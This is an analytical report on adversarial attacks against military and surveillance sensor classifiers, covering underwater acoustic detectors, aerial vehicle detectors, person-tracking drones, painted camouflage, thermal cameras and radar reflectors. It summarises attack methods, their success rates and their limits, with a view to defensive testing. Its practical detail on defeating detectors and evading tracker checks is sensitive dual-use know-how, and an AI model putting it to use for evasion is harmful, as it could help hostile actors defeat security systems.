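In one example, Inception V3 classified a 260 Hz tone as hostile with 99.0% confidence. An interfering signal with about a tenth of the tone's amplitude reduced that confidence to 0.01% but changed the spectrogram only slightly.

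In another example, the submarine emitted a 70 Hz tone and the interfering signal was nearly 20 times weaker. GoogLeNet's confidence in the correct label, "hostile", fell from 95.7% to 0.01%. The tone was still present in the received sound, because the interferer was far too weak to cancel it and its permitted band started at 100 Hz. One of the few visible differences between the two spectrograms lies near 1,150 Hz, well above every tone in the training set. The network apparently relied on parts of the spectrogram that have no bearing on whether a tone is above or below 400 Hz.

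The usual loudness of a successful interferer is less clear. Bassett and colleagues report that many of the signals were much weaker than the source and that many looked like background noise, but they give no distribution of loudness. Their method of adding noise may also have helped the interferer, because they scaled the noise at each frequency to the strength of the received tone there, which left frequencies far from the tone quiet. Noise from wind and distant shipping does not depend on what a submarine emits, and it could drown out a weak interfering signal at those frequencies.

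The loudspeaker constraint was also mild. It allowed frequencies from 100 to 6,000 Hz, but a simulation with 6,000 time steps per second cannot represent anything above 3,000 Hz. The upper limit therefore excluded nothing, and the lower limit excluded only 5 of the 129 frequencies in the spectrogram. So the experiment gives little idea of how well an adversary would do with a loudspeaker that covers only a narrow band.

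### What the adversary had to know

The simulated adversary had an exact copy of the network and knew every position, the speed of sound and the submarine's own sound. Some of this is plausible, since a navy can measure the sound of its own submarine and a detector on the seabed may stay in the same place for years. The network's weights are harder to get. Bassett and colleagues had three networks but do not report whether a signal computed for one also fooled the others.

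The least realistic assumption is that the adversary knows the random noise at the detector before it occurs. Bassett and colleagues computed a separate signal for each recording, which already included its noise. At sea, a usable signal would have to work with any noise and regardless of when the detector began its one-second window, so it would probably have to be louder. Researchers have made "universal" perturbations that work on many different images, but they had logical access. Bassett and colleagues leave to future work whether the same is possible through a physical environment.

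Small errors in the adversary's model of the water could also matter. Over 70 m, a 1% error in the speed of sound shifts the arrival time by about half a millisecond, which is half a cycle at 1,000 Hz. Over 5 km, an error of 0.014% has the same effect. A half-cycle shift is enough to turn a reduction into an increase where the interfering sound and the submarine's sound share a frequency, but it hardly matters elsewhere because the spectrogram records power and discards phase. The experiment cannot show which situation is more common, since the adversary's model of the water was always exactly right. One reason to expect errors at sea is that sharp changes in temperature bend the paths of sound in unexpected ways, as the survey *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) reports.

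Classifying pure tones is also an artificial task. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (2025) describes a ship's sound as a mixture of steady low-frequency components from the machinery and propeller, and broadband noise from the flow of water, which shifts with the ship's speed. A network trained on such sounds can use more information than one trained on tones. That might make it harder to fool, or it might give the adversary more faint patterns to exploit.

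A simple frequency detector could also separate tones at 400 Hz. Bassett and colleagues did not test one or any other non-neural model, so their results do not show that neural networks are worse than the alternatives.

The experiment shows that an adversary who knows the path between the loudspeaker and the detector can make the detector give a wrong answer, and that the physics of sound does not prevent this. The near-total success rate applies to an adversary with that knowledge and should not be assumed to hold for a detector in a real harbour.

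### Real ship recordings and unknown networks

Work on real recordings had started slightly earlier. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models*, describe their study as the first of adversarial attacks in this field. They used recordings of real vessels and altered the spectrograms directly, which requires logical access. The table gives the accuracy of four networks under a repeated-step attack, for the smallest and largest changes they tried. The last two networks are Transformers, which relate every part of their input to every other part.

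| Network | Accuracy, smallest change | Accuracy, change six times as large |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 83.8% | 6.9% |
| DenseNet | 53.1% | 2.8% |
| STM | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| UATRT | 8.1% | 0% |

Under the smallest change, accuracy ranged from 8.1% to 83.8% across networks. Under the largest, every network did worse than random guessing, which would score at least 20% with the four or five classes in these datasets. The ranking also changed, with STM moving from third to first. A buyer who compares networks at only one attack size could easily pick the wrong one.

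Feng and colleagues also found that preprocessing might help. Accuracy fell less under attack when the input was a compact summary of the spectrum's shape or a spectrogram rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Part of the apparent benefit of rescaling may come from the change in units, because a perturbation of the same numerical size represents a different physical change once the input is rescaled.

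An adversary at sea might not be able to produce these altered spectrograms. Neighbouring windows of a spectrogram usually overlap, so a real sound that changes one cell tends to change others. An edit to the image can change one cell alone, and the result may not correspond to any sound.

Two years later, *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (Tian, Long and colleagues, 2025) addressed attacks by an adversary who does not know the detector's network, including whether it takes the raw waveform or a spectrogram as input. Perturbations computed on one kind of network seldom fooled the other. On recordings of city sounds, perturbations computed on a waveform network succeeded in 96.0% of cases against a waveform network and 19.0% against a spectrogram network. Those computed on a spectrogram network succeeded in 88.6% of cases against a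 spectrogram network and 23.7% against a waveform network.

Tian and colleagues then computed perturbations jointly on two networks, one of each kind, and balanced them so that neither dominated. The strongest version of this attack succeeded in 100% of cases against one of these networks and 93.9% against the other. It succeeded in between 37.5% and 69.8% of cases against eight other ordinary networks, and in less than 9% against two networks trained on attacked examples. An attack computed on a similarly trained network might have done better against those two.

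These rates are for city sounds, but Tian and colleagues report that their method also outperformed earlier ones on ShipsEar, a public collection of ship recordings. An adversary who does not know the network is therefore at a disadvantage, but not one large enough for an owner to rely on secrecy. The perturbations are waveforms, so a loudspeaker could in principle emit something like them. In the experiments, though, the researchers computed each perturbation for a recording they already had and added it to the sound file. They also used only clips that all of the networks had classified correctly.

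| Study | Real ship sounds | Network unknown to adversary | Sound travels through water | Noise unknown to adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (2023) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bassett and colleagues (2024) | No | No | In simulation | No |
| Tian and colleagues (2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The later work makes two of the simulation's assumptions, the pure tones and the known network, look less important. It does not address the noise, and none of the three groups played a signal through real water.

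Accuracy on ship recordings can be misleading. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) notes that spectrogram classifiers can be almost perfect when the training and test data come from the same recording conditions, but their accuracy falls by more than ten percentage points when the range or the shape of the seabed changes. The three networks in the simulation were tested under the easier conditions, since their training and validation data shared the same positions and 80 tones. An intruder might therefore cause errors simply by approaching from a range that the training data did not cover.

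Some benchmark scores may also be too high because of data leakage, in which information about the test recordings gets into training. *UniqueShip* (2026) aims to reduce this problem in ship-sound datasets. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026) reports 99.1% accuracy for a small neural network and 98.9% for a support-vector machine, a non-neural classifier, on one fixed split of ShipsEar. Scores this close to 100% give a buyer little reason to prefer either model, and they don't show how either would behave under attack.

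### Cheaper deception

Navies already use false sounds to deceive acoustic sensors. Opinio Juris' *The Use of False Acoustic Signatures by Submarines* (2025) describes American decoys that imitate submarine sounds to lure torpedoes, and says Russia reportedly has similar technology. An adversary who wants to cause false alarms can use such a decoy, or replay a recording, without knowing the detector's neural network or exact position.

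Hiding a submarine is harder, because adding the sound of a second submarine does not remove the first. But the adversary can slow down to make less noise, or wait for a loud cargo ship to pass. An adversary who knows the detector's position as precisely as the simulated adversary did could also steer around it. The adversary has the most reason to use the computed signal where the submarine has to use a narrow channel, the owner relies on the network alone, and obvious noise would raise the alarm. A threat statement for a harbour detector should record whether all three conditions hold and which ones the owner could change.

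According to The Star's *China is working on an ultra-fast torpedo powered by AI* (2025), Chinese researchers have also prepared for decoys. They lacked combat recordings, so they simulated decoy sounds and used them to generate a large artificial dataset for training a recognition model. This may help against decoys that resemble the simulated ones. But an attacker could compute a signal to fool the finished model, and that signal need not resemble any decoy, so good results on the artificial dataset would be little evidence that the model could withstand it.

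The Chinese system used a "generative adversarial network", in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to an enemy. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) similarly uses the word for a training method meant to make a classifier less sensitive to recording conditions. A supplier who offers an "adversarially trained" underwater classifier should have to explain which meaning applies.

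### What a defender could do with the same calculation

A defender with several receivers may be able to locate an interferer from the sound it emits. *Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* (2025) studies this for hostile, narrowband sources at close range near underwater data centres. It notes that existing methods mostly assume cooperative sources, broadband or pulsed signals, distant sources or fixed arrays of receivers. Locating an interferer ten times weaker than the submarine beside it would be a different and probably harder problem.

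Some of the defensive work concerns side-scan sonar, which forms a picture of the seabed from echoes. Attackers can build physics into their methods here too, and the survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes an attack based on a model of how surfaces scatter sound. *ROSAR* (2024) retrained side-scan detectors on attacked images and then looked for the amount of noise at which they failed. Proving that a detector was safe below a given noise level would have taken more computing power than was available, so *ROSAR* treated it as safe if an attack found no failure within two minutes. This is a reasonable working test, but a longer search or a different attack could still find a failure, so a buyer should not accept such a result as proof.

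*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* identifies a more basic obstacle for detectors that listen to ships. Training them on attacks requires representative examples, which are difficult to generate for underwater sound.

The method of Bassett and colleagues might help the owner of a fixed detector test how well it resists interfering sounds. The owner has the classifier's weights, the detector's exact position and months of recorded noise, which is more than most adversaries will have. The owner could use these to compute interfering signals for the actual site, including signals designed to work across many samples of noise, and play them from a boat at a measured loudness. If the signals fail, an outsider who knows less is unlikely to do better by the same method. If they succeed, the owner learns how loud an interfering sound has to be and can use that figure in the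 threat statement instead of a guess.

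## Judging the exposure of cameras

Researchers have staged far more physical attacks on cameras than on underwater detectors, and the networks in these camera trials received images of printed patterns taken through real air and lenses. The results seem to conflict. In one trial, patterns still weakened a car detector from 60 metres up, while in another they had stopped working by about 30 metres. Russian crews have been painting stripes on trucks, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones, but press reports give no figure for how well this works.

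Most such cameras feed an object detector. A classifier gives an image one label, while a detector also locates the objects in it. The detector proposes many boxes, scores each for how likely it is to contain an object, and reports those that score above a threshold, often 0.5. An adversary can lower the score, change the label or make the box the wrong size. Researchers can report any of these as a success, but not all of them matter to a guard, since a truck with a box of the wrong size still sets off the alarm.

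### From printed photographs to a moving car

Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that an adversarial perturbation could still work after being printed on an office printer and photographed with a phone, though it lost some of its effect. Lu and colleagues found in 2017 that changes in distance and angle also weakened such images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) recounts these findings.

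These early attackers had computed each pattern for a single picture. A method called expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes patterns less delicate. The attacker's software imitates changes of size, angle and brightness, applies them at random to the pattern p, and searches for the pattern that maximises

- the average of L(Φ(t(p)), y) over many random changes t,

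with the network Φ, the correct label y and the loss L as before. Suppose pattern A always fools the network from one viewpoint but never from nine others, and pattern B fools it 60% of the time from all ten. An attacker who optimises for the first viewpoint chooses A. Averaged over ten viewpoints, A scores 10% and B scores 60%, so the attacker chooses B. Athalye and colleagues used the method to make a plastic turtle that a network labelled as a rifle.

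Averaging helps the attacker only under conditions they have included and simulated well. There is no reason to assume that a pattern computed for short range will work at long range, so a trial at one distance is weak evidence about another.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues tested this kind of pattern from a moving car. Black and white stickers on a stop sign caused a network to classify it as a different sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from the car. Evidently, such a pattern can still work outdoors at the short distances from which drivers read signs. But the attackers had complete knowledge of the network, which was a classifier and so only had to label the sign, not locate it in the street. Du and colleagues also consider the method laborious, because the attacker has to print the unaltered sign and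 photograph it from many angles and distances to produce a single adversarial version.

### RAND's vehicle trial

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried to use printed patches to hide a Jeep Wrangler from an aerial camera. They drove it around a remote site with a few buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a professional drone photographer filmed it from heights of up to 400 ft (122 m). In some runs the Jeep carried one or more patches, and the team also laid patches on the ground along its route.

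Three detectors then searched the video for the vehicle. All three used Faster R-CNN, a common design, but had different training data. Two were trained on overhead pictures of urban and semi-urban areas, and the third on drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. The researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of each detector, so the trial is close to the best case for an adversary.

They first added the patches digitally to images from the datasets used to train the detectors. Detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. Printed patches had much less effect. In the example frames from 100 ft, the detectors still found the Jeep but outlined it as two objects. Above about 100 ft, even this effect stopped because the camera images no longer showed the patterns clearly.

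The two tests differed in setting and target as well as in printing. The digital test used images like those each detector was trained on. The outdoor test took place in a desert, for which two of the detectors were not designed, and used a Jeep, which was not among any detector's classes. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building, although without patches all three drew a box around it in most frames. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of altitude and show examples, but they do not give a detection rate for each height, so the trial does not show how often a patched Jeep would have gone undetected at, say, 80 ft.

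The 100 ft limit depends on the camera as much as on the patches. Suppose the camera covers 70 degrees across a frame 1,920 pixels wide and looks straight down. From 100 ft, a Jeep 4.2 m long would be about 190 pixels long and a one-metre patch 45 pixels wide. From 400 ft, the Jeep would shrink to 47 pixels and the patch to 11. A lens with four times the focal length would make both as large and clear from 400 ft as they were from 100 ft.

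Camera resolution matters for the most quoted conclusion of Zhang and colleagues' report, that hiding something from realistic surveillance distances would take patches at least the size of football fields. They compare their drone with an aircraft at 25,000 ft that may be 250 km away. Their conclusion follows if the aircraft's camera resolves no finer angles than the drone's. But a camera that makes a Jeep recognisable from that distance must capture it in enough pixels, and it would also capture a patch in a number of pixels proportionate to its size. Haze and a slanting view would still make the attack harder.

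A detector is harder to fool if it can recognise a vehicle from fewer pixels than an adversarial pattern needs to work. This fits one of RAND's recommendations, to invest in a model that identifies targets at the smallest possible scale. A buyer should ask the supplier for that minimum size in pixels, because the number of pixels a vehicle covers at a given altitude depends on the lens and the sensor.

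Zhang and colleagues also suggest analysing each picture at several sizes, since they think a patch is very unlikely to work at all of them. They present this as promising but report no test of it against their patches.

### Cars seen from a balcony and a drone

Du and colleagues had more success from farther away. They filmed cars from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 m and from a drone at 60 m, about twice the height at which RAND's patches had stopped working. They printed patterns on coated paper and laid them on the cars or on the ground around the cars. A pattern on a car covered about one square metre, and the three strips around a car covered almost two square metres in total.

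Their attacker also had full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 network that they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. The attacker had computed the patterns from hundreds of photographs of the same street and car park. A spy who can photograph a site beforehand might have that advantage, but someone driving a disguised truck across unfamiliar country would not.

The table gives the average fall in the detector's score for a car. The printed results vary by car, light and movement, so the last column gives the range.

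| Scene and position of pattern | Random pattern, added digitally | Computed pattern, added digitally | Computed pattern, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the car | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% to 57% |
| Car park, on the car | 51% | 88% | 25% to 79% |

A pattern hides a car only if it lowers the detector's score below the reporting threshold, which is usually 0.5. If a car scores 0.9, a 25% reduction leaves it at 0.68 and the detector still reports it. A 70% reduction leaves it at 0.27, and the detector misses it. Some of the printed patterns lowered scores below the threshold, including one that reduced a parked car's score from 0.914 to 0.288.

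Random patterns lowered the scores by 22% to 51% in the digital test, even though they were not computed from a model, presumably because they covered part of the scene that the detector used. The printed trial had no random patterns for comparison. In the car park, printed patterns lowered the scores of two of the three cars by 25% and 49%, no more than random patterns did there in the digital test, so random printed patterns might have worked as well on those two cars. On the street, the printed patterns on the cars lowered the scores far more than random patterns had in the digital test, so computing the patterns probably helped.

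Digital results were also a poor guide to which design would work better outdoors. The pattern around the car worked better than the other design digitally but worse in print. Including simulated rain, snow and fog when computing the patterns didn't help either. Patterns computed without weather did better even on test pictures with weather added, which Du and colleagues call curious and don't explain.

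The RAND and Adelaide results are compatible, given the trials' different cameras and measures. In the Adelaide trial, Du and colleagues counted any fall in the score, on scenes that the attacker had studied. In the RAND trial, Zhang and colleagues looked for a failure to locate a moving vehicle in varied terrain. A sensor that watches one car park from a fixed height works in conditions closer to the Adelaide trial's, and a drone searching a region works in conditions closer to RAND's.

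### Patterns for detectors that the attacker does not know

Both trials gave the attacker the detector's weights, which a real adversary may not have. Patterns computed for one network have often failed against another, even one in the same family. Du and colleagues note that cardboard patterns that hid people from YOLOv2 did not transfer well to its successor, YOLOv3.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, call transfer to unfamiliar models the main obstacle to attacks of this kind. They think better simulation of light and surfaces has largely solved the problem of making attacks work in the physical world. Their emphasis is nearly the reverse of RAND's. They report that their camouflage for whole vehicles fooled a range of unfamiliar detectors better than earlier patterns did, both in simulation and in real trials. They also produced patterns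 that could mislead a detector and a network for another task, such as estimating distance, at the same time. A buyer should therefore test both networks together before relying on a second vision network, fed by the same camera, to catch the first one's errors.

A buyer cannot infer how often a truck would escape a particular detector from an attack's improvement over earlier attacks, since the earlier ones may have been weak. But the improvement does make the age of reassuring evidence matter, because a transfer rate from 2022 reflects only the attacks available then.

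*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to reducing what an attacker must know. Its attack on aircraft detection in overhead images uses only the detector's outputs. The attack outperformed a comparable earlier method on all three detectors tested and remained competitive with strong attacks that use full knowledge of the detector. The paper also reports that the printed patches worked under real imaging conditions. These patches contain little fine detail, so an evaluator should not assume that distance would blur away their effect as it did with RAND's patches.

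The attack requires many outputs from the detector, each with its confidence score, which an adversary would struggle to get without a copy of the sensor that has the same weights. Keeping the sensor and its software out of the adversary's hands therefore gives more protection against this attack than keeping the network's name secret.

### An umbrella that draws drones in

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that automatically follow a person. An operator selects the target, and a tracking network draws a box around it in every frame. The drone steers to keep the box centred and flies forwards or backwards to keep it at its original size.

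An object's height in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance. If a pattern makes the tracker draw a box half as tall as the person, the drone responds as if the person had moved twice as far away. It flies forward until the box is back to its original height, which happens at half the original distance, or 6 m if it started at 12 m. The drone will continue to approach if the box keeps shrinking.

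The researchers at the University of California, Irvine, printed their patterns on umbrellas, which a person can carry folded and point at the drone. The drone never loses its target during the attack and the tracker's confidence score stays high, so an alarm triggered by a lost target or a low score would not go off.

The tests covered three commercial drones, each of which made ten flights. The testers had no access to the drones' networks. The distances in the table correspond to the reach of a net gun (9 m) and of a known attack that projects light into the drone's cameras (6 m).

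| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started inside | started inside | 8 of 10 |

These results are stronger evidence than a laboratory success rate, because the drones were finished products and the attack had physical effects. On one flight, the team captured the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun. But the samples are small, and six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the state of the tracker.

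Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looks roughly like a standing person. A small picture of a person might be enough to mislead a tracker that is looking for a person. In digital tests against the tracker it was computed for, the pattern scored 42.0% on the study's measure of success, while a plain photograph of the tracked person scored 46.3%. The results for the commercial drones include no figures for an umbrella with such a photograph or for an ordinary umbrella, so they do not show how much computing the pattern contributed.

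When both the person and the place were new, the photograph's average score across four trackers fell to 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for a more elaborate set of computed patterns. Those patterns kept shrinking the box as the camera came closer, so their effect grew with the size of the picture. RAND's suggestion of analysing images at several sizes would need testing against patterns designed this way.

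The paper's figure of 100% success comes from tests in which the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker. In those tests, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand until the tracker's box returned to its original size. The starting distances were 6 to 12 m, so some runs began inside the 9 m limit that counted as a capture. Coming within half a metre is a harder and more informative criterion. Both elaborate patterns met it in every run, and the four simpler ones never did.

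The elaborate patterns were also less effective against unknown trackers. When the researchers computed patterns on one tracker and tried them on another, the simpler type averaged 13.1% and the elaborate type 4.0%. Despite these low scores, a pattern of the simpler type crashed two products. The scores average over strict thresholds for single frames, so they don't capture how errors build up across frames. A drone that moves a little closer in response to one bad frame starts the next frame from there. Buyers of a sensor that steers something should therefore ask for results from the complete system in motion.

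Xie and colleagues also tested existing checks for implausible behaviour in the box. One raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases against the basic attack, but in only 2.8% once they had designed the pattern to evade it. A second check still caught 52.4%, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, so it could not have distinguished the attack from an ordinary umbrella. They ran these tests on recorded video and had full knowledge of the trackers.

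The attack works best at short range. The patterns remained effective below 20 m and perhaps up to 30 or 40 m, and most consumer drones follow people from within 20 m. A police drone that follows a suspect closely is much more exposed than a surveillance aircraft. Human observers may not help much, since only 5.9% of 200 people in an American online survey found the pattern suspicious. Border guards who knew about the attack would presumably be more suspicious of an open umbrella on a dry day.

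### Tyres on wings and stripes on trucks

In 2023, photographs showed old tyres laid on the wings of parked Russian aircraft, which puzzled observers. RFE/RL reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the practice in 2024 as an example of concealment from artificial intelligence. She said many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft once tyres cover its wings.

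In June 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks with bold black and white stripes. Ukraine had stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front, partly with an American drone called the Hornet. A later picture showed a truck with swirls instead. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an Economist article, adds that some Russian drones now carry similar markings, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify.

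Both practices are crude deception because they require paint or scrap but no access to a model. The reports contain much opinion about them but very little evidence of their effect.

| Practice | Observed use | Expert opinion | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on aircraft wings | Photographs from 2023 | Moore: many vision models have difficulty | None reported |
| Stripes or swirls on trucks | Photographs from June 2026 | Divided | None reported |
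| Outlines of aircraft and submarines painted at bases | RFE/RL reports them as lures for missiles | None reported | None reported |

Given her position, Moore may have known of tests, but her published remark doesn't include a rate, a distance or a model name. For the trucks, even the purpose is only a plausible inference by outside observers.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they no longer look like the images the model was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that unfamiliar patterns would affect a detector's performance. Ukrainian analysts disagreed, according to УНИАН's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*. They argued that the striped warships of the First World War were meant to mislead optical rangefinders, and that the idea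 makes almost no sense against machine vision, which works on different principles.

The analysts' objection refutes the naval comparison made in many of the press reports, but not Humphreys's argument, which depends only on the paint being unfamiliar to the detector. It is uncertain whether unfamiliarity is enough. RAND's detectors had not been trained on the class "Jeep" but still drew a box around a Jeep in most frames, although one detector often mislabelled it. In the Adelaide experiment, however, random patterns, which required no computation, lowered detection scores. Neither result concerns a Hornet, whose training data are not public, but together they make a partial effect more plausible than either invisibility or no effect.

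Several commentators expect the paint to fail because people still make the decisions. Infobae reports that humans still fly most combat drones. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* cites the view of the Ukrainian publication Defence Express that the stripes would have little effect once a human operator can see the truck. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian state initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike.

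This argument assumes that the operator is already looking at the truck. The Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object that the software may have flagged, and one operator may supervise several drones at once. If the software fails to flag a striped truck, an overworked operator may never look at that part of the picture. If the operator does look, the stripes could make the truck easier to find. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* quotes analysts who note that such conspicuous vehicles may be easier for people to spot in open country.

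De Cubber raised a difficulty with making detectors less sensitive to paint. A detector trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military, so its makers define its targets narrowly. The roads also carry civilian traffic. A detector that accepts trucks in any colour or pattern as targets will miss fewer disguised military vehicles, but it may also flag more delivery vans.

Humphreys and The Economist's writers both expect any one pattern to lose its advantage as pictures of it enter the training data. Until then, the side that paints the pattern has the initiative, and it can change the pattern in an afternoon.

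Strike counts cannot establish whether the stripes work. Vesti.bg reports that a monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but such a count does not separate striped trucks from plain ones, or trucks that the software missed from trucks that were never in view. A useful test would be to drive the same truck, with and without stripes, past the same detector at the same distances and in the same light. The test should also include a truck in a plain but unusual colour, to check whether the stripes have any effect beyond making the truck look unfamiliar. An army with a spare truck and a captured or friendly drone could do this in a few days, but these reports contain no results from such a test.

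### What paint does to an infrared camera

A thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it usually shows a warm engine more clearly than the colour of the bonnet. The analysts in Business Standard say that paint may leave thermal imaging largely unaffected, and Defence Express suggests that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. The stripes may still appear in the thermal image on a bright day, because sunlight warms dark paint more than white paint, and they may fade after sunset.

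The network behind a thermal camera has no special protection against attack. *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs* (Zhu et al., 2021) showed that a physical pattern of heat could mislead a thermal detector of people. An adversary has to control temperature instead of colour, which takes different materials and may take power, and a thermal pattern can drift as the weather changes. A builder who replaces a visible-light camera with a thermal one avoids most printed patterns but should still include heat sources and insulating covers in the threat statement, because an adversary can use plain insulation without knowing anything about the network.

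Many night cameras use near infrared, which is close to visible light. They record reflected light, often from a lamp beside the lens. Some inks that look black to the eye are pale in near infrared, so a printed pattern may appear quite different in a night image than in a daytime one. A trial in daylight therefore does not show how the same device will perform in night mode.

### Whether simple methods beat computed ones

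RAND's report says that methods which do not attack the model are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial patterns. Its measurements support the claim of greater effectiveness only for speech recordings, where the researchers tested simple and computed methods against the same system. They made no such comparison for cameras, where their case rests on the Jeep trial and on a reasonable judgement that an adversary cannot control the angle from which an aircraft views a pattern or how large the pattern appears.

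Camera experiments that included a simple alternative had mixed results. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, computed patterns lowered scores much more than random patterns of the same size. In digital tests by Xie and colleagues, a photograph of the target worked about as well as the simpler computed patterns in familiar surroundings, but clearly worse than the elaborate ones, which were made with full knowledge of the network. So an adversary who knows the network and has only a limited area to work with benefits from computing the pattern.

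Real adversaries seldom have to work under those conditions. A tarpaulin can cover the whole truck, works from every angle and costs the same whichever network the defender has installed. RAND's judgement is therefore likely to hold wherever it doesn't matter if the truck looks strange. It is weakest where the target has to carry on as normal and look ordinary, such as a person in a public street.

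Newer work has weakened RAND's argument that attackers need too much knowledge. Guo and colleagues' attack does not need the model's weights, Liu and colleagues report better results on unfamiliar detectors, and the umbrella worked on products whose networks the researchers had never seen. In their 2022 RAND report, Zhang and colleagues warned that the low risk they found could change. But of these newer attacks, only the umbrella has published success rates on finished products, and it worked from a few metres away.

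Distance limits how well a printed pattern can fool the camera at the ammunition depot. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. At 200 m, a person is about 15 pixels tall, and a pattern across the chest would be 3 or 4 pixels wide, too few to show much of a design. At 20 m, the person is 150 pixels tall and the pattern more than 30 pixels wide. If the detector can recognise people at 15 or 20 pixels, it will usually raise the alarm before an intruder is close enough for the pattern to work. If it needs 100 pixels, it cannot detect anyone, with or without a pattern, until they are within about 30 m of the camera.

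A blanket the colour of the track is not limited by range, because it does not depend on the camera resolving a pattern. The owner should spend the first day of testing on blankets, netting and poor light, then test printed patterns at close range. If someone steals one of the site's cameras with the model's weights inside, the owner should test printed patterns first.

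## Judging the exposure of radar, lidar, radio and voice systems

Radar and lidar send out energy and measure what comes back, while a radio receiver measures whatever reaches its antenna. An adversary has to change how an object looks to fool a camera, but can also fool these other sensors by sending them a false signal. The sensor records that signal accurately, so the classifier receives false information even though the sensor is working correctly.

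An attack that deceives the sensor needs a different remedy from one that deceives the classifier. If a false echo puts the shape of a tank into a radar image, a trained analyst will see a tank too, and a better neural network will not help. If the analyst sees an empty field and only the network reports a tank, the owner can retrain or replace the network. An owner who learns of a successful attack should therefore show the recorded data to a person, or to a very different model, before paying for a remedy.

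### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes detailed images of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite. It sends out pulses, records the echoes at each position, and combines them to get the detail that would otherwise require a much longer antenna. Strong reflectors look bright in the greyscale image. Vehicles and buildings usually stand out because they have smooth surfaces and many right angles. SAR works at night and through cloud, but reading its images takes special training, so it is tempting to automate the job.

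An adversary usually changes a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image by adding energy to what the radar receives, using either strong reflectors or a transmitter. A printed patch does not work against SAR. Parking behind a hill also hides a vehicle, but only from some directions.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested corner reflectors in their 2022 study. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates joined at right angles, which send a radar pulse back the way it came. It is cheap and portable, and one only a foot wide can appear on radar as large as an object of 500 square metres. The team used images from MSTAR, a public collection of real SAR images that American defence agencies made in the 1990s. In the version they used, the vehicles are pasted into larger landscapes. They trained a detector to locate each vehicle and identify it as one of ten types, then added a reflector's simulated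 echo to the images. The score in the table, mean average precision, combines how well a detector locates and identifies objects.

| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining with reflectors present | 56% |

The deception that caused the fall to 32% was crude and required no knowledge of the network. Because retraining removed nearly all of the effect, Zhang and colleagues call reflectors a poor tactical choice. They add that reflectors attract attention, since ordinary software can find bright spots and the defender may then send a camera to look. But the retrained detector was tested on the same kind of reflector in the same position. An adversary who learns of the update can move the reflectors or use larger ones, and Zhang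 and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors could hide a scene completely.

The score also falls when the detector finds a tank but calls it a truck, even though the tank is not hidden. The simulated reflectors may also have been too bright, because they were modelled for a radar with a higher frequency than MSTAR's, and the same reflector returns a stronger echo at a higher frequency.

### When an emitter deceives the radar itself

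A transmitter gives an adversary far more control than a reflector does. Digital radio frequency memory records a radar's pulses and sends back altered copies, which can put noise or false objects anywhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an emitter could fool both people and neural networks, so an adversary would have no reason to limit it to faint patterns that mislead only a network. They conclude that, leaving aside attacks through logical access, automatic recognition does not appear to add a weakness that an adversary would exploit in the field.

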